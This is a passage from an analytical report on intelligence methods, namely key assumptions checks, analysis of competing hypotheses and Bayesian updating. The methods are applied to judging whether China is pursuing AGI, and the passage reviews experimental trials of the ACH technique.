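The worst failure is to list the assumptions and never vary them. According to Artner and colleagues, many National Intelligence Council papers opened with a section of key assumptions and then offered no alternative hypotheses. Such a section looks candid and meets part of the official standard, but the reader still cannot tell how the conclusion would change if an assumption were wrong. When a check finds an assumption that is both critical and doubtful, the U.S. Army recommends a "what if?" analysis,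 in which the analyst supposes that the unexpected event has already happened and works backwards to explain it.

For Anthropic's premise about computing power, the exercise might start by supposing that it is 2031, China has a tenth of America's computing power, and Chinese models are better than American ones. Perhaps a Chinese laboratory found a far more efficient training method, or robots in Chinese factories supplied data that nobody else had. From each explanation, the analyst can work out what to watch for now, such as a small Chinese model that matches much larger American ones with no sign of distillation. The analyst can then attach a condition to the judgment: "If Chinese laboratories remain within a few months of the frontier for a year after smuggling and distillation have largely stopped, we would no longer expect export controls to produce a 12-to-24-month lead."

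## Weighing competing explanations of a rival's behaviour

A key assumptions check tests the premises behind a single judgment. It is less useful when an analyst must judge which of several plausible explanations of the same behavior is most likely. Heuer designed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for that problem. He thought most analysts pick the answer that feels right, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does, so they miss that much of the same evidence would support other answers too. For example, in the case of China and AGI, a speech praising AI, a new data center and a bigger research budget fit almost any theory of what Beijing wants.

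The procedure has eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who hold different views.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments. Include the analyst's own assumptions, and anything one would expect to see but does not.
3. Draw a table, which Heuer calls a matrix, with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and rate how consistent it is with every hypothesis.
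4. Refine the table. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down the columns and draw tentative conclusions, trying to disprove each hypothesis rather than prove it.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and consider what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that came out badly.
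8. Name in advance the events that would show things taking a different course.

Heuer considers the third step perhaps the most important, because it runs against habit. Working across a row shows whether an item of evidence is diagnostic, meaning more probable under one hypothesis than under another. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is. In Heuer's invented example, analysts ask whether Iraq will retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement that he will not retaliate does not help them, since he might say so whatever he planned.

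### What the scoring rule discards

Heuer's rule is that the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely, and that pluses matter far less. He argues that it is easy to list many facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, but difficult to find hard evidence against one. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a numerical version in which analysts rate each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative numbers.

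Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence. Hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and Hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The rule counts only negative ratings, so A scores −2 and B scores −1. B ranks first, although four of the five items fit A very well and only one supports B, weakly.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how strong the one item against A is. Heuer suggests a refinement in which each cell holds the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose that +2 stands for 90 percent, +1 for 70, 0 for 50, −1 for 30 and −2 for 10, and that the items are independent. Multiplying down the columns gives about 0.066 for A and 0.026 for B, so the evidence favors A by two and a half to one, and the rule ranks them in the wrong order. But if the last item had only a 2 percent chance of appearing under A, the products would be 0.013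 and 0.026, and B would lead by two to one.

So the rule works when the contrary evidence is close to conclusive. Mandel and colleagues, who also ran a controlled trial of ACH, think such evidence is rare in intelligence work. They suspect the rule comes from a misapplied idea in the philosophy of science. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a claim such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" is about a particular situation, and few single reports could refute it. They also complain that the method doesn't clearly define "consistent". One analyst may mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, another that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, and a third that the two seem to go together.

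Heuer called the count of minuses a rough ranking and wrote that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. An analyst who disagrees with the result has probably left something out of the matrix and should add it. This is good advice, but it is easy to forget when each column ends in a total.

### Four explanations of what China is doing

The question "What is China doing about AGI?" has at least four reasonable answers:

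- **State drive.** Beijing is directing a national effort to build AGI.
- **Adoption first.** Beijing wants useful AI throughout the economy, and AGI is a secondary matter for the government and the main companies alike.
- **Company-led pursuit.** Chinese companies are trying to build AGI for their own reasons, and a government interested mainly in adoption lets them.
- **Hidden military program.** The armed forces are trying to build AGI in secret.

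The definition of "adoption first" mentions the companies because ACH cannot rank two hypotheses that do not exclude each other. If the definition covered only the government's priorities, it could be true at the same time as company-led pursuit. Including the companies means that evidence about what they want can separate the two hypotheses.

But China may not fit any single column. CNAS calls its four interpretations of the country lenses, and it found a mixture of them. Lenses can overlap, so evidence for one need not count against another, whereas ACH hypotheses compete. ChinaTalk raises a similar objection to asking whether "China" is racing to AGI. Its *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a Believer and a Skeptic, concludes that company founders dream of AGI while policymakers prefer practical results and investors waver. An analyst who suspects a mixture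 can add it as another hypothesis, or fill in separate tables for the party leadership, the companies and the army.

### The evidence on China

The Chinese government's clearest statement of its aims is the AI+ plan of August 2025, which sets adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. According to Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, the current Five-Year Plan makes the initiative a priority and lists AI as the top "frontier technology", ahead of quantum computing and fusion. Xi Jinping did not mention AGI when he led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes his call for an innovation system "driven by enterprises" that would join AI to industry. Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. An article in American Affairs warns American readers against assuming that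 China is settling for second best, since its emphasis on spreading AI may be a sincere strategic choice.

Chinese officials use a term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), that can also mean "general-purpose AI". In spring 2023 the Politburo called for its development. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues that, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the leaders must at least have discussed human-level machines. The Skeptic replies that the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, soon afterwards explained the phrase as AI that can do several kinds of task, in contrast to specialized AI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, had already examined the term in hundreds of Chinese documents and took it to mean a general search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, match it or exceed it. On this evidence, the Politburo's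 phrase is compatible with both the Believer's and the Skeptic's readings.

Spending and computing capacity are harder to misread. The Skeptic cites a ministry funding round that grouped AGI with the Metaverse and humanoid robots and aimed at data centers of 1,024 advanced chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised a trillion yuan, about $140 billion, to AI over five years. The Believer sees this as commitment, but the Skeptic notes that the money also covers robots, new materials and biological manufacturing. Later that year Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that there had been no sign of a Manhattan-type project. They also wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent.

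In a June 2025 paper, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the broader case that the story of a US-China race for AI dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He adds that many of its promoters stand to profit from it, and that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. But he acknowledges that he has no insight into China's defense sector, so his evidence bears on three of the four hypotheses and hardly at all on the fourth, a hidden military program.

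According to CSET, however, an expert assessment of Chinese scientific literature validates China's public claim to be working toward AGI. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a country's scientists can work toward AGI for years without a national program to build it.

The companies' aims are the least ambiguous. DeepSeek's founder has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's ultimate goal. Chow reported in June 2026, in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in AI that improves itself. By November, jacquesthibs found, the laboratory Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". But executives have investors to impress, and in early 2025 the head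 of Baidu, another large developer, said the best AI was still far from AGI.

"Tolerates" may also understate the state's role. Remler writes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the party, although practical obstacles slow the army's use of civilian AI. Company-led pursuit of AGI could therefore quickly become state-led, with few outward signs beforehand.

The best-known evidence from the armed forces is a full-page article published in January 2025 in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, teach at the National Defense University, and Hu designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. They spell out the ambiguous Chinese term once and then write "AGI" in English letters, so they probably mean the transformative kind. They argue that AGI would disrupt war far more than existing AI, partly by speeding up science,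 and that China must guard against a surprise AGI strike by an adversary. They also doubt that people could control it. The article shows that senior military academics took AGI seriously, but not that anyone was building it. It had no visible follow-up, and military writing on AI has since turned to more practical matters.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that China's leaders had become more interested in AGI, but it doesn't settle what kind of interest this was. In July a Chinese academic called the contest with the US a "knockout game" that China must not lose (Zhou, 2026, *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*). The academic also wanted an overhaul of China's innovation system, which would be odd if a well-run national drive were already under way. In September, after President Trump began to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance"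 to the new term (CNA, 2026, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*). This was diplomatic courtesy and, like Saddam's statement, is consistent with every hypothesis.

*Qiushi*'s November warning about an "intelligence explosion" carries more weight. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article does not call for slowing down.

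### Filling in the table

The table below uses the −2 to +2 scale. It omits the foreign ministry's remark, removed in step four because it does not help distinguish between the explanations. The ratings are illustrative, and other analysts could defend different ones.

| Evidence | State drive | Adoption first | Company-led pursuit | Hidden military program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI+ plan sets adoption targets (2025) | −1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
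| Politburo calls for 通用人工智能 (2023) | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| No sign of a national project that pools chips and money | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Company heads name AGI or self-improving AI as their aim | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| *PLA Daily* article on AGI and war (2025) | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| *Qiushi* warning (2026) | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| No open report of a secret military program | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum of the minuses** | **−3** | **−1** | **0** | **−1** |

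Company-led pursuit ranks first, a sensible result close to ChinaTalk's conclusion, and state drive ranks last. The problem is that a hidden military program ties with the adoption-first hypothesis in between. Several kinds of evidence favor adoption first, including the government's own plan, while the only evidence for the hidden program is one publicly available newspaper article. The hidden program scores well because a secret program implies little about what open sources should contain, so little in them can contradict it. Hypothesis B ranked first in the published example for the same reason, with mostly zeros in its column.

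In step six, the analyst identifies which items the ranking depends on. State drive is last largely because of the −2 for the missing national project, and the evidence for that rating is mostly from 2025, so an analyst should check it first. The row also combines several facts. If the table had listed the 1,024-chip data centers, the scattered chips and the thinly spread bank money separately, state drive would have received at least three minuses for what is arguably one observation. ACH has no rule against this, so a team that dislikes a hypothesis can lower its ranking by splitting the evidence against it into more rows.

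For step eight, ChinaTalk said in advance that its verdict would change if the government or major investors began radically centralizing resources while also changing their tone in public. *Qiushi*'s warning is arguably the start of a change in tone, so the main thing left to watch is whether they centralize resources. CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI, which would help detect this.

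### How an analyst's view of AGI gets into the table

An analyst's view of AGI feasibility can bias the analysis before any evidence is rated, because it affects which hypotheses the analyst lists. An analyst who thinks AGI is a century away may never list a hidden military program, seeing no reason to hide a project that cannot succeed. One who thinks it is three years away may leave out "adoption first", assuming that no competent government would move so slowly. Heuer advises separating hypotheses that evidence has disproved from those that merely lack evidence, and continuing to consider the latter. This safeguard only covers hypotheses that someone has already thought of. Hannas and colleagues admitted that they might have missed a transformative development in a provincial laboratory or "hiding in plain sight".

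The table above has such a gap. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes how exposing AI to real-world challenges in that city supports China's progress toward general AI. That suggests a fifth hypothesis, in which Beijing is pursuing AGI through adoption, expecting AI to become general by working on real problems. The AI+ plan, which counted against a state drive, would count in favor of this hypothesis. Little else in the table contradicts it, so its sum would be 0, the same as for company-led pursuit. An analyst is likely to list this hypothesis only if they think AGI might come from practical experience, and not just from larger language models.

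Assumptions about AGI feasibility can also affect how analysts rate ambiguous evidence. Suppose an analyst expects AGI within five years and assumes that Beijing's scientists do too. This analyst accepts the table's seven items of evidence and four hypotheses but rates six cells differently.

| Evidence | Hypothesis | Old rating | New rating | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI+ plan | State drive | −1 | 0 | Adoption pays for the larger aim, or disguises it |
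| Politburo phrase | Adoption first | +1 | −1 | After ChatGPT, the leaders must have meant human-level AI |
| Politburo phrase | Company-led pursuit | +1 | −1 | The state is then doing more than tolerating AGI |
| No national project | State drive | −2 | −1 | US export controls leave too few chips to pool |
| *Qiushi* warning | Adoption first | 0 | −1 | Nobody fears extinction from a secondary matter |
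| No report of a secret program | Hidden military program | −1 | 0 | The program is well hidden |

Adoption first falls from −1 to −3, state drive rises from −3 to −1, and company-led pursuit falls to −1. The hidden military program, at 0, becomes the leading explanation, although the evidence has not changed. Each new rating is arguable on its own. For instance, the Skeptic answers the Believer's point about export controls by saying that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them because nobody there believed in AGI strongly enough to gather them. All six ratings move in the same direction because they depend on the same belief about AGI.

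The last of the six is the third way in. It treats silence as concealment, which is what misled Country A's analyst. Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests of May 1998. US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term, and he thought ACH would have put a concealed test on the list of hypotheses.

How strongly silence counts against a secret program depends on how likely the program was to be detected, which for AGI depends on what the analyst thinks AGI requires. If it requires hundreds of thousands of chips and a power station, an army could hardly hide the work, and silence should be rated −1 or −2. If one brilliant laboratory with modest equipment could build it, silence means little and 0 is a fair rating. The rating should therefore come with a note on which of these the analyst assumes. It should never be positive, because a rival with no secret program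 would produce no genuine reports of one. Silence is therefore at least as probable without a program as with one, however good the concealment.

### Putting the prior back

The ACH table has no place for how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. Mandel and colleagues count this among its faults, since nothing in the method ensures that analysts consider prior probabilities or base rates. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does have a place for them:

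P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | not H) is the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The ratio of those two chances determines how far the probability moves. Evidence has no diagnostic value when the two chances are equal, because the probability then stays the same.

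For the *Qiushi* row, suppose two analysts assessing the state-drive hypothesis agree that the journal had a 30 percent chance of publishing such a warning if Beijing were running a national AGI effort, and a 10 percent chance if it were not. The warning is then three times as likely if the hypothesis is true. One analyst initially gave the hypothesis a 30 percent probability, and the other gave it 5 percent.

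| | Prior of 30% | Prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a state drive and the warning | 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| Chance of no state drive and the warning | 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
| Probability of a state drive after the warning | 0.09 ÷ 0.16 = 56% | 0.015 ÷ 0.11 = 14% |

On the US agencies' scale, the first analyst should now write "likely" and the second "very unlikely". In the ACH table both enter +1 for this item, and because pluses do not count, the sum for state drive stays at −3 in both copies. A supervisor comparing the two tables would not see that the analysts disagree.

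Analysts who follow Heuer's rule read the order of the sums as a rough order of likelihood, but the two analysts disagree about likelihood. Leaving priors out of the ACH table would be reasonable if analysts presented the result only as a summary of the evidence, so that each reader could supply a prior.

Nobody knows whether the true ratio is three, but the exact number doesn't matter much here. If the warning were only twice as likely under a state drive, the two analysts would end at 46 and 10 percent. If it were five times as likely, they would end at 68 and 21 percent. In both cases they remain more than 35 points apart. Only a good deal of strong, independent evidence would bring them close to agreement. Four independent items, each three times as likely under a state drive, would bring them to 97 and 81 percent. The evidence on China's intentions is neither that strong nor that independent,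 so the analysts' conclusions still depend mainly on their priors.

### Making feasibility a stated variable

The two priors might reflect different knowledge of Beijing. They might also come entirely from different views about machines. Suppose both analysts would give a state drive 33 percent if AGI is buildable by 2035, and 2 percent if it is not. The first analyst gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 90 percent, and the second gives it 10. Then

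first analyst: 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.30

second analyst: 0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05

Those are the two priors. As with the two papers on Country B, the whole difference comes from the analysts' feasibility priors.

Heuer's second step allows assumptions into the list of evidence, so an analyst could simply add a row reading "AGI is buildable by 2035". It would do little good, because the row would contribute a minus or two like any other, while the belief affects every column and many of the ratings. Doubling the columns, with one version of each hypothesis for a world where AGI is buildable and another for a world where it is not, would make eight, and Heuer regards more than seven as unmanageable. It is simpler to keep the table as it is and handle feasibility outside it:

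1. Write down the milestone and the date, for example "AI that does nearly all computer work as well as people, by 2035".
2. Before rating any evidence, give each hypothesis two probabilities, one assuming that the milestone is achievable by then and one assuming that it is not.
3. For each diagnostic item, estimate how probable it is under each hypothesis, and use Bayes' rule to update both sets of probabilities.
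4. Report both results, and state separately the probability that the milestone is achievable.

With the figures above, the *Qiushi* warning raises the probability of a state drive from 33 to 60 percent if AGI is buildable by 2035, and from 2 to 6 percent if it is not. A minister can then see that the question about Beijing depends on a question about technology, and can ask somebody else about the technology. (Weighting 60 and 6 by the second analyst's 10 and 90 percent gives 11 percent, not 14. The reason is that, on these assumptions, a sign that Beijing is pursuing AGI is also a slight sign that AGI is buildable, and it should raise the 10 percent to about 15.)

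The 2 percent is the most doubtful figure. It implies that Beijing would almost never start a national drive for something that cannot be built in time, which is plausible only if China's leaders judge the technology correctly. Governments have spent heavily on technologies that did not work, and a leadership alarmed by American talk of superintelligence might do so again. If the figure were 20 percent instead of 2, the two analysts' estimates would start at 32 and 21 percent and would move to 58 and 45 after the *Qiushi* warning. Most of their disagreement would disappear, although one of them would still think AGI nine times likelier than the other does. How closely Beijing's beliefs follow the facts about AGI is a question about Chinese politics and science advice, so a China specialist can work on it without having a view on when AGI will arrive.

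## What trials of analysis of competing hypotheses found

Handling feasibility separately fixes one fault in ACH, but it doesn't show that the rest of the method improves judgment. Researchers have tested whether ACH does so in trials with intelligence analysts, law students, university graduates and mock expert witnesses. With one partial exception, none of the trials below found that ACH made people's conclusions more accurate, and a few found signs of harm.

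### The explosion on the USS Iowa

Heuer designed ACH largely to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. In a small test from 1999, the method helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tried a harder problem in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), a report for the research organization MITRE that was published in a journal in 2008. Their 24 participants were employees of a large research company, and half had worked as intelligence analysts.

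Participants had to judge why a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa exploded in April 1989, a question nobody has conclusively settled. A crewman might have rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have hidden a device to kill himself and others. The researchers sent out 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, arranged so that ramming and sabotage looked strongest at first and friction looked strongest by the end. The ACH group rated each item as it arrived, while the other group rated the items only after reading all of them.

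The groups with and without ACH both favored ramming on average at the end, so ACH did little to change first impressions. Participants also gave more weight to evidence for the explanation they already preferred. The correlation between prior confidence and later ratings was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people with no experience as analysts, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without, but those groups had only seven and five people, and ACH showed no benefit for experienced analysts.

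Participants rarely misread which way an item pointed, but their existing beliefs affected how strongly they rated it. Two analysts of China could likewise agree that the lack of a national project counts against a state drive toward AGI, and differ only on whether to rate it −1 or −2. Mandel and colleagues show how much that choice matters with an example in which three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three analysts give A a total of −5. The first uses −2 freely and gives B −6, the second uses it for two of the three items and gives B −5, and the third saves it for near-proof and gives B −3. By Heuer's rule, A wins for the first analyst, ties for the second and loses for the third, although they agree about the evidence.

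### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

In the best-known trial, Mandel and colleagues tested 50 UK intelligence analysts, most of them new to the job. They randomly chose half to take a half-day ACH course before the task, and the rest took it afterwards. The task was to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. Acanda made up 5 percent of the region's population, Bango 20, Conda 30 and Dengo 45. The analysts knew twelve facts about the man, such as his age group and languages, and how common each was in every tribe. From these figures, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities, which are 8 percent for Acanda, 15 for Bango, 46 for Conda and 31 for Dengo.

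The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 points on average and the untrained group's by 21, compared with 33 for random numbers. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, and they were about equally poor at ranking the tribes. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written notes to see how they had worked.

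| What the analysts did | With ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all twelve facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of which facts were diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on particular assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
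| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(Some figures cover fewer than 25 people because the notes did not always allow a judgment.)

ACH made analysts more thorough in several ways, but not more accurate. One likely reason, shown in the third row, is that 22 of the 25 people who followed the ACH steps ignored the tribes' population shares. The steps never mention such base rates. An analyst who handled all twelve facts perfectly but left out the shares would have given Acanda 36 percent and Conda 33, and so picked Acanda, which was in fact the least likely tribe.

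Only five of the ACH group followed Heuer's rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Nineteen counted evidence on both sides, which is arguably better reasoning but means that the trial tested ACH as analysts practise it. In the control group, 16 of the 25 drew a table of their own, so that group was not relying purely on intuition. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because it used one problem and 50 mostly inexperienced people, and the answers were not far from guesswork. It does not support the CIA primer's description of ACH as "highly effective" with large amounts of data.

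### Splitting a question raises the total

The four tribes covered every possibility, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent. The totals averaged 154 percent in the untrained group and 177 percent in the ACH group. When Mandel and colleagues asked only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals averaged 98 and 95 percent, respectively. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, in which people give the parts of an event more total probability than the whole. The usual explanation is that people judge each possibility by the support they can find for it, and naming a possibility makes its support easier to find. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, students estimated the chance of a terrorist attack by Al Qaeda and the chance of one by anybody else. Together, these estimates were 2.4 times as high as their estimate for terrorism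 in general.

A team could inflate its feasibility prior in the same way. If its members are asked separately for the probability of AGI by 2035 through larger language models, through robots that learn from the physical world, and through a method nobody has found yet, their answers will probably add up to more than the probability they would give for AGI by 2035 by any route. A long chain of conditions, like the one for Country B, lowers the estimate instead. A team can therefore change its estimate a lot without learning anything about AI, so a reader should ask how the question was divided.

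### Uncertain and overlapping evidence

Defenders of ACH object that real intelligence never comes with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, responded with a task closer to police work, asking 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each file contained a background check that used the words "likely" or "highly likely" and reports from two informants, graded for reliability on the NATO scale. The cases had no right answer, so the researchers measured whether people's judgments were consistent with each other and with their own interpretations of the words and grades.

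ACH did not help on any measure. Three of the cases were mirror images of the other three. People who used ACH gave mirrored cases probabilities that differed by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 for people who did not, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups gave the two explanations probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent, and both stayed much closer to even odds than their own reading of the evidence justified.

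Participants also gave worthless evidence some weight in their ACH tables. A report that is as likely to be false as true should leave the ratings of both hypotheses equal, but participants rated it in favor of whichever hypothesis it named. They gave it about a third of the weight of a report they considered certain. An analyst assessing an AI program can make the same mistake. The statement "Our destination is AGI" names a hypothesis, so the analyst gives it a plus, even while thinking founders would tell investors that whether or not it was true.

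Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a step-by-step version of Bayes' rule and found that neither improved accuracy. ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Much of the evidence on China overlaps in this way, since several commentators may be repeating one official speech.

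### Was there a bias to correct?

Several later trials tested for confirmation bias and whether ACH reduced it. Martha Whitesmith used a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons, according to an abstract in ScienceGate's online research listing *serial position effects*. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, Whitesmith's 2019 paper found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence.

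In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them choose six questions to ask from a list of 24. Half the questions could incriminate the suspect and half could help to clear the suspect. One group had learned about ACH and the other about biases in general. Both groups preferred the questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no bias against the suspect to correct. The ACH group also did not apply the method properly.

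Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, an online guide to the method, lists two more recent studies with similar results. In 2025 Jana Otzipka found no confirmation bias among 222 law students who assessed an ambiguous homicide. In 2024 Dhami and four other researchers reported that most of 62 Dutch military analysts did not show the bias in the first place. In a separate experiment with 161 people, the standard ACH layout, with hypotheses across the top, did not reduce the bias, but a table with hypotheses down the side did. This is a single result, mostly from students choosing between two hypotheses, but the layout is easy to change.

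The most recent trial did find a bias, and ACH did not remove it. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people who knew how to assess witnesses to review a child sexual abuse case. They randomly told each person that the defense, the victim's side or the court had hired them. People working for the defense put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than people working for the victim's side did. Those who used ACH were no more even-handed than those who followed the standard German procedure. That procedure also requires assessors to test alternative hypotheses, so the trial measured only what the ACH table adds. Still, the result suggests that ACH may not remove bias when people assess a rival's AI program for a ministry or company with a stake in the answer.

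### Making the numbers add up, then averaging

Mandel and colleagues got much better results by correcting the analysts' answers afterwards. They first replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that totals 100 percent. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent total 120, so each would drop by five points, to 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. They then averaged the corrected figures across all 50 analysts, which cut the error to 9 points, 61 percent below the original. Averaging just three analysts achieved most of the gain.

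The 61 percent figure overstates how well informed the analysts were. Someone who ignored the evidence and wrote 25 percent for each tribe would have been wrong by about 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst after the first correction. Averaging pulls scattered answers towards 25 percent each, and Mandel and colleagues found that it improved random numbers by about as much as it improved the analysts' figures. However, averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which it could not do for random numbers, so the group had some real information.

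A 2018 study of forecasting in US intelligence agencies found that forecasts from a classified prediction market, which pools analysts' estimates, were substantially more accurate than forecasts reached by conventional analysis. Mandel (2019) favors such methods but advised readers to be somewhat skeptical about the size of the advantage and about whether pooling caused it.

Suppose an analyst gives state drive 30 percent, adoption first 50, company-led pursuit 60 and a hidden military program 20, which adds up to 160 percent. Correcting the total by subtracting 15 points from each leaves the hidden program at 5 percent. Dividing each figure by the total, which did slightly better in the 2018 trial, leaves it at 12.5 percent. That difference would matter to an official planning for unlikely dangers. Both methods work only when the list of hypotheses is complete. Otherwise, they assign the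 probability of any unlisted explanation, such as Beijing pursuing AGI through adoption, to the four listed ones. An "anything else" column reduces that problem.

### The defense that accuracy is not the point

Supporters of structured techniques reply that the trials measure the wrong thing. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, calls the techniques "thinking tools" that are valuable mainly because they improve the quality, transparency and defensibility of reasoning. A commander who can see the assumptions and the rejected alternatives can judge how sound an assessment is, and reviewers can learn from the record later. Gustafson also suggests that rigorous use of the techniques may explain why US and British analysts foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when French and German analysts did not. This is very weak evidence, because those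 countries also differed in their sources and in much else.

The argument about transparency is stronger, and the 2019 study partly tests it. All 25 analysts trained in ACH produced a table that a supervisor could read, and far more of them than in the untrained group checked what their conclusion depended on. But 9 of the 25 reached a final conclusion that did not match the ratings in their own table, so the table would have misled a reader about how they reached it. Only one applied the rating scale consistently from row to row. A reviewer should therefore compare the table with the conclusion before trusting either.

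ACH is also said to widen the range of explanations people consider. This would matter for AGI, where the list of hypotheses already reflects the analyst's beliefs. Most trials could not test the claim because they gave participants the hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues mention an experiment with 27 junior engineers in which ACH users did not consistently come up with more hypotheses than people using two other techniques. They also describe a study of 20 students who used either plain ACH or a version that prompted them for their premises and for critical questions about each argument. The prompted group stated its assumptions more explicitly. Both samples are tiny, but the second result suggests that analysts should do a key assumptions check alongside the table, since filling in the table does not require them to state their premises.

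Mandel and colleagues respond to the complaint that their task was too tidy by saying they see no compelling reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a murky one. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A checklist helps people who would otherwise forget something, and participants had little to forget because they were given all the hypotheses and evidence on two sheets of paper. But agencies train analysts in ACH at public expense, so its supporters should have to show that it works.

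### No trial has asked whether a technology can be built

None of these experiments used a question about disputed technical feasibility. The Iowa problem was technical, but it concerned the cause of something that had already happened. Whitesmith's case was closest to a threat assessment, but the question was whether one country was building nuclear weapons, which nobody doubted could exist. The trials are therefore indirect evidence about how the technique would work on questions of AGI feasibility.

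Some lessons from these trials should apply to AGI assessments. Anyone can check whether a set of probabilities adds up, or whether a conclusion matches its table, without knowing when AGI will arrive. But the British analysts were given the population shares, and most of the ACH group still ignored them. The equivalent base rate for AGI is the prior probability that it is feasible. No census can supply that figure, so analysts would have to estimate it themselves, and they are even less likely to include it.

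Training may help with this. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, briefly taught 43 analysts to lay out probability problems with tree diagrams that divide a population into groups. Their probabilities became more consistent with each other and with Bayes' rule, though Mandel tested them immediately afterwards, so the benefit may fade. For the *Qiushi* warning, the skeptical analyst would draw a tree dividing 1,000 imagined cases into 50 with a state drive and 950 without. The warning appears in 15 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, so 15 of the 110 cases with a warning involve a state drive, the same 14 percent that Bayes' rule gave. The prior is the first branch of the tree, which makes it hard to leave out.

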